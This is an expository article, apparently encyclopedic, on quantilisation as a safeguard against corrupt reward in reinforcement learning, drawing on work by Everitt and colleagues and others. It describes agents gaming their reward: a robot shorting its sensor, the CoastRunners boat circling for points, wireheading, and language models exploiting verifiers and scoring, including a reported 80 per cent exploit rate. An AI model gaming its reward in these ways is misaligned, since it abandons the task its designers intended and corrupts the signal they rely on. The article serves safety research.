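# Quantilisation under corrupt reward: giving up observed reward to gain robustness

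## Corrupt reward and the quantilising agent

Quantilisation is a way of limiting how hard an artificial agent optimises. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the options that score well on its measure of success, rather than taking the highest-scoring one as a conventional agent does. AI safety researchers study the method mainly as protection against errors in that measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The designers wanted help around the house, but a robot built to maximise reported reward will stay in the shower, and the signal it receives will never show that this is a mistake.

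### States, reward and regret

The robot learns by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical signal. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the environment is in one of a finite number of states, such as "robot in the kitchen, cake in the oven". The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, here between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has observed so far. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning.

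An ordinary MDP has a single reward function. Everitt and colleagues split it in two. The *true reward* R(s) is the reward that state s deserves by the designers' intent, and the *observed reward* R̂(s) is the number that reaches the agent. A corruption function C connects them, state by state:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

An MDP with such a function added is a *corrupt reward MDP*, or CRMDP. C_s returns the true reward unchanged in the kitchen, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. A *corrupt state* is one where the observed reward differs from the true reward. The agent's policy can depend on the history of states, actions and observed rewards, which does not include true rewards.

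The model covers more than faulty sensors, because the mathematics is the same whatever the source of the error. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that learned a boat-racing game and found that it could score by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The points are the observed reward, and progress along the track is the true reward. The model also covers wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward channel. The corrupt states are then those in which the agent controls the channel.

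The analysis measures performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent can expect to collect over t steps than the best policy would if it knew the environment from the start. Since the agent does not know which CRMDP it faces, the analysis considers a class of them and uses the worst-case regret, the largest regret the agent has in any member of the class. Time-averaged regret, which is regret divided by t, lies between 0 and 1. If housework earns a true reward of 1 and showering earns 0, a robot that always stays in the shower has a time-averaged regret close to 1.

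### Why more data does not help

Most reinforcement learning methods already allow for noisy rewards, but averaging out noise does not correct the shower's reward. Suppose the kitchen's true reward is 0.7 and its sensor readings scatter around that value from visit to visit. The error in the average of n independent readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so after a hundred visits the typical error is a tenth of that of a single reading. The shower sensor reads 1 on every visit, so its average stays wrong, and further visits only make the agent more confident in it.

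*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) considers an adversary who can replace reward samples with any values, but only in a fraction ε of the time steps. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each state. The paper proves that these estimates can end up arbitrarily far from the true values even when ε is small, since a reward of 1 that is read as −300 once in a hundred visits averages about −2. It proposes a trimmed-mean version that keeps every reward reading for each state-action pair, clips extreme values to cut-offs computed from the data, and averages the result. After T steps, the error of this version is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a remainder of order √ε.

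Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, extend the guarantee for tampered samples to data from a single run through the environment and prove that no method can avoid an error of order √ε. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, let the adversary falsify the observed next state as well as the reward.

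None of this helps the robot, because trimming relies on most of the readings for every state being true, so that the false ones stand out or at least cannot dominate. Every reading in the shower's history is a false 1, so the trimmed mean is also 1 and the algorithm returns the corrupt reward with full confidence. An adversary that can corrupt a limited number of samples therefore poses a different problem from an environment with a limited number of corrupt states, even if the total number of false readings is the same.

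Recent experiments on language models show a similar divide. Developers often train these models with a verifier, a program that supplies the reward by marking each answer right or wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final performance. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy as 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with a sound verifier.

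The share of errors at the start of training is a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse even when the verifier initially accepts very few wrong answers, because the model learns to produce the trigger. Such a trigger is much like the shower, because the policy can keep returning to it for inflated reward. Random errors can also do lasting damage, however. Gupta and Joshi report cases of this, including a Llama model that collapsed when the rewards for 30 per cent of the questions were flipped.

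### The No Free Lunch theorem

Data alone cannot expose a corrupt state, and Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy can overcome this problem without some restriction on the corruption. In the class of CRMDPs that contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after similar results in optimisation.

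The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Start with an environment μ that has true reward R and corruption function C. In the mirror environment μ⁻, the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The agent's observed reward in the mirror is then

C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s))

which is exactly the observed reward in μ. The transitions are the same as well. An agent therefore receives the same observations in both environments, with the same probabilities, and acts in the same way. Yet whatever true reward it earns at a given step in one, it earns 1 minus that amount in the other. Writing G(μ, π) for the true reward that policy π can expect over t steps,

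G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

Let M be the most true reward that any policy can collect in μ, and m the least. The worst policy in μ is the best one in the mirror environment μ⁻, where it collects t − m. The regret of π is M − G(μ, π) in μ and t − m − G(μ⁻, π) in μ⁻. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Since M − m is the regret of the worst policy in μ, choosing μ to make this regret as large as possible gives the theorem.

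In a simple version of the robot's dilemma, the robot chooses between showering and baking cakes, and observes a reward of 1 for either. In one possible world, baking has a true reward of 1 and showering has a true reward of 0, so the reward observed for showering is corrupt. In the other, the true rewards are swapped. A robot that always showers has a regret of 1 per step in the first world, as does a robot that always bakes in the second. A robot that picks one activity by coin toss and sticks with it has an expected regret of one half per step in either world. With only two activities, this is the lowest worst-case regret possible under the theorem.

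One objection is that the class is too broad, since it includes worlds in which every reading is the reverse of the truth. Everitt and colleagues largely agree, and call the result unsurprising because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem shows that the agent's experience cannot supply this connection, so someone has to assume it.

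### What to assume about corruption

Observed and true reward can differ greatly in the cases of interest, so the most obvious assumption, a small bound on the difference between them, fails. In the shower, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is about 0. The gap is also large in the boat race's lagoon.

Everitt and colleagues instead assume that at most q states are corrupt (Assumption 12). The assumption also allows for a set of states that the designers have certified as safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the laboratory. Without such a set, the largest possible share of corrupt states is a = q/|S|, where |S| is the total number of states. Nothing restricts how wrong the observed reward in a corrupt state may be or which states are corrupt. The corrupt states may be the q states with the highest observed reward, in which case a reward maximiser would settle on one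 of them.

Other assumptions can also make the problem solvable. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that true reward varies smoothly from state to state, while corrupt reward differs sharply from the rewards of nearby states. Their method needs a measure of distance between states such that the true rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them. The algorithm ranks states by how badly their observed rewards violate this rule and removes the worst ones until no violation remains. In a small grid world with inflated rewards in two corners, a standard learner ended with an average true reward of 48. With the detection algorithm it reached 64, the same as a learner with access to the true reward, though it needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes. Someone must supply a suitable distance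 measure, which may be hard to do for a real household.

Richer data can also help the agent overcome corrupt reward. If the robot can ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth, the answer does not pass through the faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can recover the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q different states, in which case it takes a majority vote. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other observations against which to check the shower's reward. Quantilisation is for situations where the agent can rely on neither smoothness nor observations from other states, and it does not try to identify which states are corrupt.

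To analyse it, Everitt and colleagues add Assumption 14, under which the environment is *easy* in these respects:

- From any state the agent can reach any other in finite expected time, so it can never fall into a trap.
- In every state some action keeps the agent there for certain.
- For every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states has reward below δ.

The last condition requires at least half the states to have a true reward of 1/2 or more, and at least a tenth to have 0.9 or more. This excludes needle-in-a-haystack environments, in which a single state is valuable and corruption hides it. Taken literally, it also excludes a true reward of exactly 0, since every state must have a true reward of at least 1/|S|, but this minimum is only 0.001 in an environment of a thousand states.

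Everitt and colleagues concede that the assumption that the agent can stay put typically fails outside toy problems and bandits (tasks where the agent repeatedly chooses among fixed options). They find a weaker form of the condition on high rewards more plausible, because there are usually many ways to earn reward even where most states earn none.

### How the quantilising agent chooses

The δ-quantilising agent has one parameter, a threshold δ below 1 on the same scale as the rewards. It proceeds as follows:

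1. It walks at random until it has visited every state at least once, and records the observed reward of each.
2. It keeps the states whose observed reward is at least δ. These form the candidate set, S^δ = {s : R̂(s) ≥ δ}.
3. It draws one state from the candidate set, each with equal probability.
4. It goes to that state and stays there.

Suppose the robot records a reward of 1.0 for the shower, 0.9 for baking, 0.85 for laundry, 0.8 for dusting and 0.3 for standing in the hall. With δ = 0.8, every state except the hall is a candidate. The robot ends up in the shower with probability 1/4, whereas a reward maximiser would certainly end up there. Observed reward doesn't affect the choice among states that meet the threshold, so the shower is no more likely to be chosen than dusting. A threshold of 0 would make every state a candidate, and a threshold just below 1 would leave only the shower.

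The agent draws only once. If it draws the shower, it stays there permanently, so its only protection is the low probability of that draw. Its regret is an expectation over the draw, and any single robot may do much better or much worse than this average.

This procedure relies on each part of Assumption 14. The agent needs free movement to complete its survey and return to the state it drew, and it needs an action for staying to carry out the last step. The condition on high rewards keeps the candidate set large by ensuring that at least (1 − δ)|S| states clear the threshold. Everitt and colleagues explain this condition in terms of true reward, but their proof also relies on it for observed reward, which determines membership of the candidate set.

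Ordinary noise in the observed reward requires only a small change to the agent. It visits all the states many times, until it knows the average observed reward of each to within a narrow margin, and then applies the threshold. In the long run its guarantee is the same as without noise. Repeated visits don't correct the observed reward in corrupt states, so the random draw is still necessary.

Everitt and colleagues also define a version that chooses among policies, for environments in which the agent cannot stay in one state. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed a quantilising agent before either version was defined. As summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, her agent ranks actions from some base distribution, for example the actions a human would be likely to perform, and picks at random from the top few per cent.

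Everitt and colleagues use q for the maximum number of corrupt states, while Taylor's paper uses it for the fraction of the base distribution from which the agent samples. Here q keeps the first meaning, a = q/|S| is the corresponding share of states, and p is Taylor's fraction. The threshold δ is a level of reward, so the number of states that reach it depends on the environment, whereas p fixes the size of the eligible group in advance and the reward level needed to qualify varies.

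## How much observed reward a lower threshold gives up

With a threshold of 0.8, the household robot has four candidates, whose observed rewards average about 0.89. A reward maximiser gets 1.0, so the robot gives up about 0.11 of observed reward per time step. With a threshold of 0.9, only showering and baking qualify, and the loss falls to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot may also end up standing in the hall, and the loss rises to 0.23.

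Lowering the threshold never reduces the loss of observed reward, because any state it adds has a lower observed reward than every state already in the candidate set and so lowers the average. An agent that wants twenty options must accept the twentieth best, which may have a much lower observed reward than the single best option a maximiser would choose. The agent also gives up some reward while it initially surveys the states, but the survey ends after a finite time, so it doesn't affect the long-run average.

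### The floor and the average

The threshold δ is a floor on the agent's observed reward, so if the best observed reward is 1, the agent gives up at most 1 − δ. Most candidates usually lie above the floor, and the expected sacrifice depends on their average:

expected sacrifice = 1 − (average observed reward in S^δ)

Suppose the observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The candidates' rewards are then spread evenly between δ and 1, so they average (1 + δ)/2. The expected sacrifice is therefore (1 − δ)/2, half the most the agent could lose. A threshold of 0.8 gives an average of 0.9 and an expected sacrifice of 0.1.

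The floor, δ, matters for worst-case guarantees. In their proof that the quantilising agent has limited regret, Everitt and colleagues count each uncorrupted candidate's true reward as only δ, because in the worst environment none of them has more. In a more favourable environment, the agent will do better than the proof guarantees. The average predicts observed reward better than the floor does.

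Neither number measures true reward. The average includes the inflated readings of any corrupt candidates, so the honest candidates may be worth much less than the average.

### Three reward profiles

The formula (1 + δ)/2 holds only for evenly spread rewards. Three invented environments show how much the observed reward lost by lowering the threshold can vary. Each has 100 states, and only the state with an observed reward of 1 is corrupt, with a true reward of 0.

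- **Evenly spread.** The observed rewards are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 1.
- **Plateau.** Below the corrupt state at 1 are fifty states at 0.83. The other 49 are at 0.1.
- **Sparse.** Below the corrupt state at 1 is a single state at 0.3. The other 98 are at 0.05.

The table gives the size of the candidate set at five thresholds, followed by the expected sacrifice of observed reward.

| Threshold δ | Evenly spread | Plateau | Sparse |
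|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 states, 0.05 | 1 state, 0 | 1 state, 0 |
| 0.8 | 21 states, 0.10 | 51 states, 0.17 | 1 state, 0 |
| 0.5 | 51 states, 0.25 | 51 states, 0.17 | 1 state, 0 |
| 0.2 | 81 states, 0.40 | 51 states, 0.17 | 2 states, 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 96 states, 0.48 | 100 states, 0.53 | 100 states, 0.94 |

Where the table shows a sacrifice of zero, the corrupt state is the only candidate, so the quantilising agent behaves exactly like a maximiser and gains no robustness. In the sparse profile, this remains true until the threshold drops to 0.3.

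At a threshold of 0.8, the agent gives up more observed reward on the plateau than in the evenly spread profile, but it also has more than twice as many candidates. For the same number of candidates, 51, it gives up 0.17 on the plateau and 0.25 in the evenly spread profile. The difference between the sparse and evenly spread profiles is much larger. With two candidates, the agent gives up 0.35 in the sparse profile and 0.005 in the evenly spread profile, where the threshold is 0.99.

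The plateau also shows that the average observed reward can be far above the floor. No state has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.83, so lowering the threshold from 0.83 changes nothing until it reaches 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, the floor allows a loss of up to 0.8, but the expected loss is still 0.17. A designer who knows of such a gap can set the threshold anywhere inside it without giving up more observed reward, so the exact value does not matter.

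In the sparse profile, the two candidates at a threshold of 0.3 are the corrupt state, with a false reward of 1, and an uncorrupted state, with a true reward of 0.3, so their average is 0.65. On the plateau, the corrupt state barely affects the average, which is 0.833 with it and 0.83 without it.

Only the evenly spread profile has enough high observed rewards for the proof by Everitt and colleagues. The proof allows at most 20 of the 100 states to have an observed reward below 0.2, but the plateau has 49 and the sparse profile has 98. In the shorter conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that the loss of performance may be much greater when high-reward states are scarce or corrupt states are numerous. They also recommend the quantilising agent in that version, for its robustness at a "sometimes reasonable price".

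### Reward distributions in real tasks

Real tasks can combine features of these profiles. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) measured how scores are distributed in five standard control tasks. For each task, the study generated 10,000 small neural networks of each of three designs, with random weights, and ran each network for 20 episodes without training.

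In CartPole, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. With the simplest network design, the number of networks declined through most of the range of mean scores from 10 to 190, then rose sharply in the top bracket, from 195 to 200. More than 3 per cent of the 10,000 networks scored above 195, which counts as solving the task. A quantilising agent that drew its policy from these networks with a threshold of 195 would have over 300 candidates and would give up at most 2.5 per cent of the highest possible score.

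The distributions differed greatly between tasks and also depended on the networks. When Oller and colleagues removed the bias inputs, which are constant inputs to the neurons, the share of high scorers generally rose, especially in two versions of a task about driving a car up a hill. The observed reward an agent gives up by choosing widely therefore depends on the options it draws from as well as on the task. These experiments involved no corrupt reward, so they don't measure how much protection a wide choice gives against it.

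Agents that learn from examples may not always get more observed reward by choosing from a smaller top share of options. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained agents to imitate the best-scoring share p of human demonstrations in three tasks. A smaller p brought more observed reward in Mountain Car and in Hopper, a task with a simulated jumping robot, but there was no clear trend in Video Pinball. The rule that a smaller p brings more observed reward holds for exact draws from a known set of options, and Carey points out that the trained agents only approximate the distribution they are supposed to draw from.

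### The boat race

The best-known estimate of how much observed reward is given up in a real task concerns the boat-racing agent, first described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI had included the game CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing.

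The agent circled a lagoon that held three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players without needing to finish the course.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the targets in CoastRunners as reward shaping, in which designers give an agent some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra reward is potential-based, meaning that it equals the change in some fixed measure of the agent's position. Under such shaping, ignoring any discount on later rewards, a boat that returned to its starting point would gain no extra reward overall. The targets in CoastRunners reappear, so the boat collects more reward on every lap of the lagoon.

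Everitt and colleagues take the 20 per cent figure as the margin by which circling outscored a winning strategy. They infer that a quantilising agent would probably need to give up only about 20 per cent of its observed reward to choose from a large range of winning policies.

The 20 per cent estimate needs a small correction. If human players average 100 points, the agent averages 120, so dropping to the human average means giving up 20 points out of 120, or about 17 per cent. On a scale where the agent's score is 1, the human average is 0.83, the level of the plateau in the invented profile. Giving up a full 20 per cent would lower the threshold to 96 points, slightly below the human average, so the estimate is a little too cautious on this count.

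The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. OpenAI compared the agent's score with the human average, but did not report whether those players won, how widely their scores varied or what a typical winning run scores. A player who races for the finish may skip targets that a slower player would collect. If winning runs typically scored 40 per cent less than the human average, they would earn 60 points against the agent's 120, and the threshold would have to fall to 0.5 for a typical winning run to qualify. Winning runs could also score more than the human average, in which case the observed reward given up would be less than 17 per cent.

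OpenAI also reports that the agent scored higher than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way, which limits this more favourable case. Including a normal finish in the candidate set therefore means giving up some observed reward. OpenAI doesn't give the size of this gap, so we can't get the missing figure from its account.

Even if we knew the gap between the two average scores, it would determine only where the threshold must lie. The boat cannot earn points by staying in one state, so the agent would have to choose among policies, and many slightly different ways of circling the lagoon might clear the threshold too. We would also need to know how many policies of each kind score above it to tell whether the "large range of winning policies" exists.

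Everitt and colleagues present the estimate as speculation. They tested their quantilising agent only in a small grid world. Carey also cites the boat race but ran experiments on other tasks. The 20 per cent figure is best read as a plausible guess about one game, and the plateau profile shows what must be true for it to hold.

### Wireheading

Avoiding wireheading may mean giving up far more observed reward than avoiding the lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a very advanced AI system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value. The agent in the lagoon scored only 20 per cent more than it would have in ordinary play because it still had to earn its points under the rules of the game. An agent that controls its reward channel can set the reward to any value the channel can carry.

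Everitt and colleagues consider it plausible that wireheaded states yield significantly more observed reward than normal ones. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, wireheaded states might have an observed reward of 1 and useful states 0.1. Any threshold above 0.1 then excludes every useful state and leaves only wireheaded ones. If there is one wireheaded state and 99 useful ones, a threshold of 0.1 admits them all, and the agent gives up 0.89 of observed reward in expectation.

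This loss of observed reward is nearly as large as the one in the sparse profile at its lowest threshold, but here the agent has many honest alternatives, each worth as much as ordinary work can be. The reward it gives up is almost entirely false. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a quantilising agent may often earn more true reward than a maximiser in such a case.

Their expectation depends on wireheading policies being comparatively rare, so that a random draw is unlikely to pick one. They argue that overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions, which most policies would never carry out by accident. This argument is about policies in general, however, and an agent may draw from a narrower collection in which exploits are common.

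Recent evidence on language models makes that a practical concern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model tried to exploit the scoring in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, though some of these exploits may have failed. Even so, a quantilising agent that took its options from such a model's behaviour on such tasks could not assume that exploits were rare, and giving up more observed reward would not by itself make them rare.

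## Why a random choice can earn more true reward than maximising

A reward maximiser gives up no observed reward, but it can miss almost all the true reward on offer. Everitt and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 16, even for environments that are easy in the sense of Assumption 14 and have very few corrupt states. Let S_risky be the set of states that the designers have not certified as safe. For some classes of such environments, the maximiser's worst-case regret, averaged over a long run, is

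1 − 1/|S_risky|

With a hundred risky states, this regret is 0.99. It is the highest possible in these classes, where every true reward lies between 1/|S_risky| and 1.

### When the best-looking state is the worst

The proof uses an environment with n risky states and n actions. Action k takes the agent from any state to state k in one step, and repeating it keeps the agent there. The possible rewards are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Only one state, s\*, has an observed reward of 1, and another state, s′, has the lowest possible observed reward, 1/n.

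Suppose n is 100 and the observed rewards run evenly from 0.01 to 1. In one environment in the class, all these rewards are correct and the maximiser does perfectly. In another, they are all correct except at s\*, where the true reward is 0.01, and at s′, where it is 1. The maximiser observes the same rewards in both environments, so it goes to s\* in both. In the second, it earns 0.01 per step, while an agent that knew the environment would earn 1 at s′, so the maximiser's regret is 0.99.

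The second corrupt state, s′, has the highest true reward but the lowest observed reward. Corrupting it also keeps the environment easy. If only s\* were corrupt, two states would have a true reward of 0.01, and the condition on high rewards allows just one. Swapping the rewards of s\* and s′ keeps the number of states at each level of true reward the same. The theorem therefore assumes that at least two states may be corrupt.

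Adding good states does not help the maximiser. In an environment of a million states built in the same way, with two of them corrupt, its regret is 0.999999. The result is also relevant to practical algorithms, because basic Q-learning converges to the maximiser's behaviour in simple settings. However, the theorem is about the worst case and does not establish how often a maximiser will encounter such an environment.

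### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues analyse a more careful Bayesian agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward. It starts with a prior probability for each environment in the class, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward. If it learned that the shower's reward was probably false, it would stay away from the shower. Yet its worst-case regret is the same as the maximiser's (Theorem 16).

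The agent fails because even after visiting every state, it has no data with which to check the rewards it observed. It uses its prior to calculate each state's expected true reward from these observations, then settles on the state with the highest expectation. Suppose that under its prior, a reading of exactly 1 is probably a fault. The household robot then avoids the shower and chooses baking, which has an observed reward of 0.9. But the class contains another environment with the same readings, in which baking has the lowest true reward and the least promising state has a true reward of 1. The robot chooses baking in both environments because it can't tell them apart.

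Changing the prior only changes which observed reward the agent prefers, and a corrupt state can supply whichever one it prefers. If the prior led the agent to prefer the lowest observed reward, the agent would fail in the environment where all observed rewards are true. The proof requires only that, in some environment, the agent prefers one state to all others after visiting them all. Almost every prior meets this condition, although some highly uniform ones do not.

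A strong argument for the Bayesian agent is that, by definition, no other agent has lower expected regret under the Bayesian agent's own prior. If the designers know how their sensors tend to fail and build this knowledge into the prior, the agent's choice may be excellent. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, expresses doubt that a prior can anticipate the faults of options that an agent has heavily optimised to look good under that same prior. It raises the same doubt about human judgement.

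The Bayesian agent also has no reason to choose at random, because it maximises expected reward. The expected reward of a random draw is an average over the states that could be drawn, so it can't exceed the expected reward of the best of them.

### The guarantee for a random draw

The quantilising agent relies on the limit to the number of corrupt states, and its guarantee follows in four steps:

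1. Every state in the candidate set S^δ has an observed reward of at least δ.
2. At most q candidates are corrupt, because the whole environment has at most q corrupt states. In the worst case, each of them has a true reward of 0.
3. The other candidates, of which there are at least |S^δ| − q, are honest. Their true reward equals their observed reward, so it is at least δ.
4. The agent draws each candidate with equal probability, so it draws an honest one with probability at least 1 − q/|S^δ|.

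Multiplying the reward in step 3 by the probability in step 4 gives

expected true reward per step ≥ δ(1 − q/|S^δ|)

An agent that knew the environment could earn at most 1 per step, so the time-averaged regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/|S^δ|).

With a threshold of 0.8, the household robot has four candidates, and only the shower is corrupt. Its expected true reward is therefore guaranteed to be at least 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. The actual expectation is about 0.64, because baking and laundry are worth more than the threshold. A maximiser would choose the shower and earn no true reward, so the robot gains 0.64 of true reward by giving up about 0.11 of observed reward.

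Lowering the threshold δ reduces one factor in the bound but usually raises the other by adding candidates, which dilutes the corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues use the condition on high rewards to derive the threshold that gives the best guarantee. The four steps above don't use that condition, but they guarantee nothing if q is at least as large as |S^δ|, since every candidate may then be corrupt.

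Corruption can also make a state look worse than it is, as with s′ in the proof of Theorem 16. The quantilising agent usually leaves such a state out and misses its reward. The bound still holds because it already compares the agent with one that earns the maximum of 1 at every step. In the hundred-state environment where the maximiser has regret 0.99, a quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 has 21 candidates, of which only s\* is corrupt. Its expected true reward is about 0.85, so its regret is about 0.15.

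### True reward in the three profiles

A maximiser earns no true reward in any of the three invented profiles, because it settles on the corrupt state. For the quantilising agent, the table lists the minimum true reward guaranteed by the bound with q = 1, followed by the actual expected true reward.

| Threshold δ | Evenly spread | Plateau | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
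| 0.8 | 0.76, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.49, 0.73 | 0.49, 0.81 | 0, 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.59 | 0.20, 0.81 | 0.10, 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.05, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.46 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Expected true reward is the same at every threshold δ between 0.1 and 0.83, because the agent chooses among the same candidates. The guarantee rises with the threshold, because it includes only δ for each honest candidate. At a threshold of 0.83, the guarantee is 0.83 × 50/51, or about 0.81, which equals the expected true reward. The agent gives up 0.17 of observed reward and earns about 0.81 of true reward in expectation, while the maximiser earns none.

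In the evenly spread profile, an agent with a threshold of 0.8 earns an average true reward of 0.85, about 0.05 less than its average observed reward. The gap comes entirely from the corrupt state, which the agent has a 1 in 21 chance of selecting.

The agent gains much less in the sparse profile. With two candidates, it has an even chance of drawing the honest state worth 0.3, so its expected true reward is 0.15. Maximising would earn it zero, but it gives up 0.35 of observed reward for this gain. At the lowest threshold, the agent almost never draws the corrupt state, but it earns only 0.05 because nearly every honest state is worth that little.

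### Why the choice has to be random

An agent could also lower its target without choosing at random. It might stop at the first state it finds with an observed reward of at least 0.8, or take the tenth-best state. Economists call the first approach satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. But, as MIRI notes, maximising can itself be a very effective way to satisfice. The shower's observed reward of 1 meets a target of 0.8, so a satisficing agent could still choose it.

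The argument against the Bayesian agent also applies to any fixed rule. Given a list of observed rewards, the rule always selects the same state, so an adversary who knows the rule can make that state worthless while leaving its observed reward unchanged. Choosing the state with the tenth-highest observed reward protects the agent if the top state is corrupt, but not if the tenth is. Even if only one of 51 candidates is corrupt, a fixed rule can select it every time.

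An adversary who knows the agent's full procedure still cannot predict which state a random draw will select. Corrupting q candidates gives the adversary at most a q/|S^δ| chance of success. Equal probabilities make this chance as small as possible, because if some candidates were more likely than others, the adversary could corrupt the q most likely ones, whose combined probability would exceed q/|S^δ|.

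This protection works only if the corruption is fixed before the draw. An adversary who could wait for the draw and then corrupt the chosen state would defeat a random agent as easily as a predictable one. The corruption function in a CRMDP does not change over time, which rules out such an adversary. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the agent's own actions can change the corruption.

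Carey finds that fixed choices have a similar weakness when the agent has human demonstrations that are acceptable on average. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action may have zero probability under the demonstrations, so it could be arbitrarily harmful without changing their average. An agent that always takes one action then has no performance guarantee, even if it chose that action by weighing reward against similarity to the demonstrations.

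Everitt and colleagues compare quantilisation with Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. Quicksort picks one item from a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. Sorting n items takes a number of steps proportional to n log n on average, but to n² in the worst case. For a million items, that is roughly twenty million steps on average and a trillion in the worst case. A simple version that always picks the first item hits the worst case when the list is already sorted, which is common. Shuffling the list first makes the worst case very unlikely, whatever the original order.

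Shuffling items that already arrive in random order achieves nothing, and Everitt and colleagues concede that randomising is equally pointless for an agent whose environment places its corrupt states at random. On the plateau, it would lower the expected true reward. Suppose that one of the hundred states, chosen at random, has its true reward set to 0 while its observed reward stays the same, and that observed and true reward are equal in all the other states. The maximiser's state has a 1 per cent chance of being the corrupt one, so its expected true reward is 0.99. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 runs the same risk, but its expected true reward is only about 0.83.

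### Goodhart's law

The case for quantilisation therefore depends on corrupt states tending to be the ones a maximiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that this happens in the shower and boat race examples, and that it would be highly unlikely if corruption were unrelated to the agent's preferences.

This can happen without an adversary. Suppose a fault strikes a random room of the house and pushes its sensor reading to the maximum. A maximiser will still be drawn to the fault, because it goes wherever the reading is highest. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that merely keeping a language model's high-scoring outputs can likewise concentrate a system on the scorer's mistakes, even if nothing in the system represents them. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt that adopted an automated judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass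 rate for a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

The pattern of the errors matters more than their size. Wahi notes that if every score is too high by the same amount, the options keep their true order, so selecting the highest score does no harm. Selection goes wrong when the errors raise some options' scores relative to others.

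Even small random errors have some effect of this kind. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen for its high estimate will on average be worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85. An agent that picks this option gets less than it expected, but it could not have chosen anything better. With corrupt reward, choosing the highest estimate can lead the agent to an option far worse than the alternatives.

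Economists know the wider pattern as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law, including the disappointment that Smith and Winkler describe, which arises whenever a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. In another, extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the agent out of the range where the correlation holds. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because mild optimisation may give no sign of the breakdown.

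*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a good measure fails at its maximum. A language model produces one of three outputs:

| Output | Frequency | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
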